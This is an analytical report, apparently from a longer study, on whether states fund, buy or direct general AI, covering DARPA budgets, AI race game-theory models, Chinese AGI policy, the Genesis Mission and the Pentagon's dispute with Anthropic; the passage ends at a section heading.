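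*DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports the director's description of a five-year, $2 billion plan that would include all the agency's AI investments. That is about $400 million a year. Georgetown's lowest estimate for DARPA is higher, at about $530 million a year for 2018 to 2020, which again shows how much the totals depend on the definition used. Spread evenly over 50 programmes, the plan would give each one $8 million a year, less than DARPA would have spent on the cancelled phase of BICA.

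Companies were already spending on a larger scale. DeepMind alone lost about £470 million (roughly $600 million) in 2018, mostly because of spending on staff and computing. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, half the value of DARPA's entire campaign.

The gap has since grown much wider. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion of capital spending in 2025, mainly on servers and data centres, and early in 2026 it planned to roughly double that. At the 2025 rate, it spent as much as AI Next's whole budget every eight days. Not all of that equipment is for AI, and very little of it is for what DARPA would call basic research. But if general AI depends on computing power at this scale, DARPA could not build it with anything like its present budget, which is less than 5 per cent of Alphabet's capital spending in 2025.

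Even a few million dollars of defence money could matter a great deal to an idea that no company wanted, as was often the case with neural networks before about 2010. Since then, companies have had strong reasons to fund anything that might make a model more capable. Defence agencies have had more to offer on questions that matter less to ordinary customers, such as whether a system will still work when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

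### What an ambitious solicitation proves

David Gray Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Lucy Suchman studied how the Pentagon writes its solicitations by collecting 7,187 documents it issued between 2007 and 2023, using software to find recurring programmes and themes, and reading selected examples closely. They argue that the relationship is one of "mutual enlistment", in which the Pentagon recruits researchers for its military aims and researchers persuade the Pentagon to adopt their scientific interests.

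Daphne Koller's experience at Stanford shows the process from a researcher's side. In the 1990s she wanted to use probability in a DARPA programme that relied mainly on logic. Gunning, who managed that programme too, gave her some money, and her methods worked well. He and his colleagues then wrote them into the solicitation for the next programme, which also funded her. Anyone who read only that solicitation might have thought that DARPA had decided to pursue probability by itself and then recruited researchers to do the work.

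Widder and colleagues also describe a common device they call "one small problem": a solicitation praises a method, admits that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix it. Reinforcement learning, for instance, had enjoyed "dramatic success" at chess and Go, but a 2021 solicitation doubted whether it would transfer to practical problems. This approach reassures officials that their earlier money was well spent and gives them a reason to spend more.

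Officials also adopt topics that are fashionable among researchers. One programme for university teams emphasised control theory in the late 2000s, then shifted to big data and the study of networks around 2012. In the Vannevar Bush fellowships, the neuroscience section covered sleepless soldiers and brain injuries in 2016. Later versions presented brain research largely as a source of ideas for AI, and the 2023 version suggested that neuroscience might help to make "giant steps towards general AI".

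An official probably thought this would be good. But the sentence is part of a case for funding neuroscience, in a fellowship scheme that covers subjects as different as materials science and quantum computing. A neuroscientist with no intention of building a general AI could win the money and do excellent work on the visual system of monkeys.

The military justifications can be just as loose. According to an Army solicitation for research on laser sensing, the results "could be used" to direct artillery. Officials may add a weapons use to a scientist's idea much as they add general AI to a plan for studying the brain. A solicitation can therefore overstate an agency's interest in general AI or in weapons.

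Ambitious wording in a solicitation is weaker evidence that an agency is committed to general AI the more often uncommitted agencies use it too. Suppose that an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agency is committed, and that committed agencies use ambitious wording in 90 per cent of cases and other agencies in 60 per cent. Reading an ambitious solicitation should then raise the observer's estimate to only about 14 per cent.

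Whether funding continues is more revealing. If committed agencies take their most general programme into a second phase 80 per cent of the time, and other agencies do so 10 per cent of the time, a second phase would raise the original estimate to 47 per cent. Cancellation, as happened to BICA, would lower it to about 2 per cent.

Some Pentagon officials also steered researchers away from deep learning, the method that companies would soon turn into general-purpose models. In solicitations from 2017 and 2018, they complained of its "crippling fragility", and in several they told applicants not to use it. But DARPA had been paying for deep learning research since 2009, and in 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used the method to analyse drone video. Widder and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that the Pentagon considered deep learning wholly unsuitable for military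 problems until about 2020. The Pentagon's many offices disagreed about which kind of AI would work, so a solicitation from one is weak evidence of what the others wanted.

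## Are states racing each other to general AI?

The incentive argument depends on a rival state trying to build general AI. If there is none, a government can leave the research to companies without much fear that an enemy will build it first. American officials usually name China as the rival, and many of them talk as if the two countries were already racing. Whether they are depends largely on what the Chinese government wants, and specialists in Chinese policy disagree about that.

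### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what happens when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by skimping on precautions. A team could be a company or a country. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
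- *µ* determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by taking more risks.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

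Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. If both took every precaution, A would win safely, by −0.2 to −0.5. But B could overtake A by lowering its safety below 0.7, A could respond by lowering its own, and so on. They stop at what economists call a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The stopping point depends on what the teams know:

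1. *Neither team knows any capability, including its own.* Both choose a safety level of 0.5. Lowering it to 0.49 would make a team about one percentage point more likely to win, but winning is worth only 0.5 because the AI fails half the time. It would also add a percentage point of risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out. A wins, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster.
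2. *Each team knows only its own capability.* Each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A chooses 0.4 and wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.
3. *Both teams know everything.* B has nothing to lose, since A's success would be as bad for it as a disaster. It is willing to drop all precautions and score 0.5, so A has to lower its safety to about 0.3 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

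Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities. The first row below is the example above, and each later row changes one thing about that example.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
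| Capability matters more (µ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. In the third case of the example, halving the enmity would let A choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. B would then value A's success at 0.5, so letting A win would be worth 0.3 to B (0.6 × 0.5). To overtake A, B would have to lower its own safety to 0.3, and winning would then be worth no more than 0.3 to B.

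More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team rarely wins when there are many teams. With the importance of capability (µ) at 5 and the enmity between teams (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

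An enmity of 1 may be plausible for a government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. According to Lawfare, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has already said that the danger of moving too slowly on military AI outweighs the danger of imperfect alignment.

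The strangest result is that knowing about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut safety, but without that knowledge it cannot tell that it needs to. Taken literally, this means spying on a rival's progress could increase the risk even if both sides learned only the truth.

A later model gives a different result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises 2026 work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms keep racing if the risk is low and stop if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The older model assumes that the race will happen, so information affects only how much safety the teams give up. When the players can choose to slow down, information can help them do so. The later model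 is closer to the position of two governments that have not yet committed themselves.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. This fits the model's prediction that weak teams take the biggest risks, although the players had far less to lose than a government would.

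A race may be dangerous even for a careful team. *Against Racing to AGI* points out that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. A team that would have spent two years studying one generation of systems might have six months before it had to build the next.

The model assumes that a race is already under way, so it doesn't show that states are racing. It does show that a mistaken belief in a race could be harmful, since a team that thinks it has a close and hostile rival will cut its precautions whether or not the rival exists.

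### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, then argue that those assumptions are reasons not to. Their subject is superintelligence in the older sense, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states understand this and want above all to survive.
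2. If so, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It would have good reason to steal the research, or to attack the data centres before the project was complete.
3. The United States could avoid this in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely. Or its rivals might expect to win, in which case the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety.
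4. The advantage would probably be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, because gradual progress would let other states catch up or intervene. But sudden progress also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system, and a system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if nobody controlled it.
5. Even a superintelligence under perfect control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. An American project might therefore destroy the democracy that its supporters wanted to protect.
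6. Both states would therefore be better off if neither raced, and each has reason to race only if it expects the other to.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays only against a rival that is also racing. They illustrate it with payoffs, which are as follows for the state making the choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
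| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round. That would make holding back the best choice in every case, which contradicts their text.)

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so even a rather distrustful state should hold back.

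These payoffs are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If holding back alone were worth −20 instead of 0, because the rival could dominate the state for ever, the state would need to be about 72 per cent confident that its rival would hold back too. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would be the better choice even against a rival that was certain to hold back, and the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

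Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a rational state would race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It will go ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20. An agreement that brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

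The fifth step is the weakest, because it treats the state as a single person. A concentration of power would be terrible for most citizens, but the leader who gained it might welcome it, particularly in a country that is not a democracy. Katzke and Futerman support the second step with a war game in which countries losing the AI race regularly ended up in open conflict with the country ahead. People may take more risks in a game than in office, but the motive for conflict is plausible.

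The argument works best against people who expect a decisive advantage, such as Aschenbrenner. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner has to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it. If the advantage would be modest, as Weisiger thinks, states have less reason to race but also less reason to agree to a treaty, and they might fund general AI much as they fund better aircraft engines.

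### Could a state hide the project?

Much of this argument depends on whether other states would notice a superintelligence project. If they would, a government could not race in secret, and two governments that agreed to hold back could check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think the project would be very hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that American analysts could also monitor the electricity use of Chinese data centres, track smuggled chips, and keep lists of the most important researchers.

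A government would find it difficult to hide the construction of the data centre, but easy to hide its purpose. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because military and civilian systems look much the same and both are widely used. They think superintelligence would be different, since its development would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is doubtful while companies use some of the largest data centres to train general-purpose models for sale. A government could put a secret project inside one of them, and the building would look the same from above.

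Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 50 ordinary large data centres and one that houses a secret project. Analysts flag the secret site 90 per cent of the time, but they also mistakenly flag 10 per cent of the ordinary ones. They will flag about five ordinary sites, so a flagged site has only about a 15 per cent chance of being the secret one.

Inspectors could settle the question by examining the computers on site, but they might learn military or commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other. This would help protect military secrets but not commercial ones.

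The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a small real-world test of how well outsiders can judge an AI developer. Its success in early 2025 surprised investors so much that American technology shares fell sharply, although later analysis suggested that anyone could have predicted its performance by extending existing trends. Intelligence agencies know more than investors do, but outsiders still disagree about whether DeepSeek reported its training costs accurately, even though it published its models.

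Hiding a project could also become easier. Katzke and Futerman note that satellites would be less useful if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

Under the original payoffs, a state needs only 11 per cent confidence that its rival will hold back, so imperfect monitoring might be enough. If holding back alone would be a catastrophe, the state needs 72 per cent confidence, which photographs of buildings are unlikely to provide.

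### What the Chinese state has said and funded

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its targets for that year included a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and breakthroughs in areas such as brain-inspired intelligence, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council also wanted AI to strengthen national defence, and called for military and civilian researchers to share their results. These defence goals did not commit the armed forces to pursuing general AI.

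The plan also mentioned mathematical models and theory for "data-driven general artificial intelligence", a phrase quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025). The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI in the American sense or simply "general-purpose AI". The second meaning covers any model useful for many tasks, so a Chinese official who uses the term may not mean a machine with human abilities.

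The meaning is clearer for the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 with support from Beijing's city government and two national ministries. It works with Peking and Tsinghua universities, and its director, Song-Chun Zhu, returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of people, so the Chinese state is certainly funding research on general AI by name.

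Zhu's approach is closer to DARPA's BICA than to OpenAI's work. He doubts that larger language models will lead to general AI, and thinks a system must learn by interacting with the physical world. If he is right, BIGAI could matter a great deal without one of the world's largest data centres, but otherwise it may produce interesting research while companies elsewhere build general AI by other means.

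Local governments have also adopted the term. In 2023 Beijing issued measures to share computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition that attracted more than 120 companies. Another in Anhui drew over 300 teams and offered subsidies to some winners that set up in the province. In 2025 Shanghai announced a programme with five branches, including brain-inspired AI and AI for science. The Anhui and Inner Mongolia competitions were for applications, which suggests that the organisers meant general-purpose AI, since AGI did not yet exist to be applied.

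In August 2025 China's State Council issued its "AI+" policy, the *Opinions of the State Council*, which called for AI in virtually every industry and part of society by 2035. The policy did not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026).

The current five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, mentions general AI. In Euclera's English translation, the government promises to encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". It will also study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A separate list of brain science projects includes new treatments for brain disease and a plan to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system".

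Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called China's plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought the mention mattered because officials' promotions usually depend on the priorities in such plans. But the plan mentions AGI only briefly, while referring to AI 52 times, according to a specialist in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Another specialist in the forum, Johanna Costigan, noted that the government's annual work report for 2026 left AGI out. She concluded that the government considers AGI worth researching over the long term but does not want to stake the country's future on it.

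There is less evidence about the Chinese armed forces. By 2020, two general AI projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had worked with military medical researchers, but this does not show that the military had a programme to build general AI. Among smaller states, the clearest case of a defence laboratory with a general AI project was in Singapore, and that project had apparently ended by 2020.

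### What Chinese companies want

Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said he wants to create AGI.

Chinese developers have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion by May 2026, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and robots instead. This may be partly out of necessity, because American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China. Low spending therefore does not prove that the companies or the government would be unwilling to spend more if they could.

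The line between state and company is also less clear in China than in the United States. According to Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, the Chinese state makes its goals profitable for companies rather than ordering them to build particular models. It has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and some data centres that use Chinese chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. These incentives encourage self-reliance and widespread use of AI. They would help a company trying to build general AI, but the company would benefit equally from selling software to factories.

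The five-year plan gives companies more freedom to choose their technical methods on state-funded projects. So if a Chinese company builds general AI, the government may well have supported it without having chosen that goal.

### Two readings of the evidence

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the observation that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. China and the United States are plainly competing in AI. The dispute is about whether both governments, particularly China's, are trying to be first to general AI.

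The Jamestown Foundation thinks China is pursuing general AI. It says the Chinese Communist Party has steadily turned a vague interest in general intelligence in 2017 into an explicit national goal, and that the Party sees widespread use of AI as a way to support frontier research. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The state also builds computing centres and sets standards for companies.

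But Jamestown counts almost any ambitious AI policy as a step towards AGI. It treats the AI+ policy's support for AI agents and large models as evidence that China is pursuing AGI, though it concedes that Xi did not use the term in an important 2018 speech on AI. By the same standard, nearly every government with a plan for large language models would be pursuing AGI.

CSET, the Georgetown centre that estimated the Pentagon's AI spending, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that China has by no means given up its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI and is backing several routes at once, including large models, brain-inspired AI and robots that learn from their surroundings. BIGAI alone shows that some such pursuit exists, but not how much the government is willing to spend or whether it is in a hurry.

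By contrast, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concluded in 2025 that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon, and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They think the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of China to argue against regulation.

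AI companies have a motive to exaggerate the threat from China. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. But a company can exaggerate a real threat, so its motives are little help in judging what China is doing.

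*Transformer*'s article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. But it does offer direct evidence that China's government had made no concerted effort to bring computing power under central control, a step it describes as necessary for any serious state project. China's five-year plan does call for a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that its purpose is to send work to underused data centres. This saves money but does not give any single developer a giant cluster.

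If you expect general AI to come from ever larger models, the absence of a giant cluster is strong evidence that China is not racing. It is weaker evidence if you expect general AI to come from robots or brain-inspired systems, in which case places like BIGAI matter more. The two sides therefore disagree partly about Chinese policy and partly about how general AI will be reached.

A state trying to be first to general AI would probably hide its best work, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. So far, China has instead encouraged its companies to publish their models for anyone to download, although there are some signs of caution. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, and one contributor to the DigiChina forum noted that nothing in the five-year plan would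 stop companies from closing their models.

On balance, the Chinese state is funding general AI as one of several long-term possibilities, while putting most of its political effort into getting AI into the economy. That commitment is weaker than a race would require under the incentive argument. The commitment could strengthen quickly if the government built one of the very large clusters it is studying and gave it to a single developer.

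### Could the story make itself true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's deeper worry is that the idea of a race may be self-fulfilling. If American officials believe in it and speed up, Chinese officials may conclude that they must do the same, and each side will then have real evidence that the other is racing. When a trust dilemma goes wrong in this way, two states that would both prefer to hold back end up racing because each has lost confidence in the other.

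Talk of a race may already be making it harder to argue for restraint in China. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 began by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told *Transformer* that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai shortly afterwards said this declaration made life very difficult for people in China who wanted safety rules.

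There is better evidence that Beijing responds to what Washington does. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society finds China's current five-year plan much more concerned with security than the previous one, which came out before the main American controls on chips. The current plan puts far more emphasis on making China self-sufficient in chips and software. The Chinese government was reacting to a real shortage of chips, not just to speeches about a race, and it mainly tried to make more of its own. But having its own supply of advanced chips would also make it much easier for China to join a race to general AI if it later decided to.

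## Is the US government building general AI, buying it or directing it?

The US government's actions since 2024 are a better test of the three positions than DARPA's old programmes. In 2005 no general-purpose AI model was for sale, so an agency that wanted one had to fund the research. By 2024 several companies were selling them, so the government could choose between buying a model and funding research.

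A government *builds* general AI if it pays to train a general model and controls the result. It *buys* if it pays to use a model that a company would have trained anyway. It *directs* if it uses law, contracts or pressure to change what a company makes, when the company releases it or who may use it. Some acts fit more than one category. For example, a contract for a military version of a commercial model is mostly buying, but it also gives officials some say in what that version can do.

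### The Manhattan Project that Congress did not start

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a 12-member congressional advisory body, proposed that Congress fund a project modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or beats people in every kind of thinking and surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to the older sense of superintelligence.

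The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between government agencies and the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for orders under the Defense Production Act, which would put the government's suppliers ahead of other buyers. Despite its name, the proposal did not call for a government laboratory, and the state would instead have made a very large purchase from private companies.

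Congress has not set up the programme. One likely reason is that private investors were already paying for much of what the commission wanted. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. A member of Congress who accepted every premise of the incentive argument could still have seen little point in spending public money on the same thing.

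The episode shows that an official body had accepted the incentive argument, though that body had no budget to commit. Two years is a short time for Congress, so its inaction is better evidence of the government's present priorities than of what the government would do in an emergency.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the government project that most resembles a general AI programme. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, runs the mission. CIO Dive describes a plan for a single platform that would give researchers powerful computers, government scientific data, AI models and tools for AI-assisted experiments.

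Suppose a laboratory wants an alloy that stays strong inside a fusion reactor. A model trained on decades of test results might generate 10,000 recipes. A simulation could narrow these to 50, which a robotic laboratory could make and test. The results would then go back into the model to generate better recipes. The government can contribute an unusual amount to this work because its laboratories own data and equipment that no AI company has.

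Project Genesis is meant to speed up science. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*, the administration hoped for progress in materials, semiconductors, quantum technology and energy. The order gave the department 120 days to catalogue useful datasets and develop ways to record where the data came from. This is sensible preparation for scientific AI, but a general AI would also need to learn jobs outside the laboratory.

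Genesis includes AI agents that could plan and run research in many fields, and they would be more useful the more general they were. But the department seems to expect companies to supply the general-purpose models. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The government would provide data, scientists and computers, and the companies would provide their models.

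The early funding was modest too. The order provided no new money, and the department announced just over $320 million in first investments that December. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 averaged about that much every 31 hours.

The department's computers are a better reason to watch Genesis. In October 2025 it announced plans for Solstice, a computer at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Solstice could train a large general-purpose model, although the leading companies are building bigger computers. If the department reserved most of Solstice for a single model of this kind and hired a few hundred people from the AI companies to train it, Genesis would become a general AI project. As announced, Genesis builds scientific AI and uses companies' general models, which mostly supports the third position.

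### Buying general-purpose models

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop AI agents for military work ranging from office administration to combat. When the Pentagon signed OpenAI's agreement in June, it committed about $2 million, or 1 per cent of the maximum.

Even if the Pentagon spent all $800 million, that would cover only a small part of what the four companies spend on developing models. They would have trained those models without the Pentagon, so these agreements are clear cases of buying.

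In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its roughly three million staff could use commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that helps units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, use the tools. A paratroop division and a payroll office can now use the same general-purpose model for different jobs, which suggests that armed forces want more than narrow tools.

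The Pentagon requested $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group, more than 67 times the combined ceiling of the four agreements. This gap reflects manufacturing costs more than which kind of AI the Pentagon values, because every drone has to be built in a factory, while a company can sell the same AI model to another customer at little extra cost.

The security memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, made buying general-purpose models official policy across the national security agencies. It directed agencies to give their staff advanced models quickly. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt the best models "from multiple vendors". The Pentagon had already had trouble depending on a single vendor.

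### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Negotiations had begun in late 2025. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports months of messages between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. The Pentagon insisted on being free to make its own decisions about national security.

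In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5.01 p.m. on a Friday to agree. When the deadline passed, he wrote on social media that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power and also sell to the military.

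The formal measures were narrower. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, each under a different law, labelling it a supply-chain risk, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, which have so far disagreed.

| | First designation | Second designation |
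|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 3252, a Pentagon purchasing law | Section 4713, a government-wide purchasing law |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (28 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

In California, the judge found that Anthropic's products posed no real threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The government was expected to appeal. In Washington, the majority accepted that the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain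 risk*).

In practice, little had changed since April. Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified work off Anthropic's models within weeks.

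The second designation was probably still in force in early December. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse still thought the full court was likely to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

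This was an attempt to direct a company, and so far it has not changed Anthropic's policy. A supplier can refuse a contract's terms, as Anthropic did. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that did not trust Claude could simply stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that there was a real prospect of "new red lines" and that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. A designation goes further than ending a contract because it also stops other contractors from using the model in their work for the Pentagon. It may also discourage other developers from setting their own limits.

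The dispute also complicates the argument that armed forces want dependable narrow systems. The Pentagon was asking for fewer restrictions on a very general model, including on its use in weapons, yet its main complaint in court was about dependability. Anthropic trains and updates Claude, so officers could not be sure that a future version would do what the current one did. A navy that buys a finished mine-detection program has less reason to worry that its maker will later change what it does.

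At this point, Hegseth and his officials had a good reason to build a government model, since no supplier could impose conditions on it. Instead, they moved their work to other companies' models. This is the strongest evidence so far for the third position, because the government kept buying even after buying had gone badly.

The US government asked for more than standard products, and by September the Pentagon was already using "military-tuned" versions of frontier models. Tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples, such as military plans and reports, and it usually costs far less than training a new model. It gives officials some control over what a model is good at, but the company still decides how to develop the next generation.

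### Early access by agreement

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave intelligence officials a formal role in releases of commercial models. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, helps to run secret tests of how well models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

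Participation is voluntary. A developer that takes part can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is still developing would be covered
2. give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
3. work with officials to choose those partners, such as companies that run power grids, so that they can repair their software before the model is more widely available

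The tests concern hacking, so they might cover a narrow program that is very good at finding software flaws but not a more general model that is poor at it. The order also says that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A developer can decline to take part and still release its model.

Officials finished the framework for handling frontier models by the August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was suing another part of the government for calling the company a security risk.

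The framework gives the government a small, optional role in deciding who may use the next model. Officials can help choose its first users, but the company still decides what the model is for and can sell it to almost anyone afterwards.

Early access is also useful for intelligence. If the NSA learns that a new model can break into a common type of router, it has up to 30 days to warn American network operators before other organisations get the model. It might also be tempted to use the flaw against foreign networks. The order allows for limits on how the government may use a model during this period, but because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell how strict those limits are.

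### The September accord

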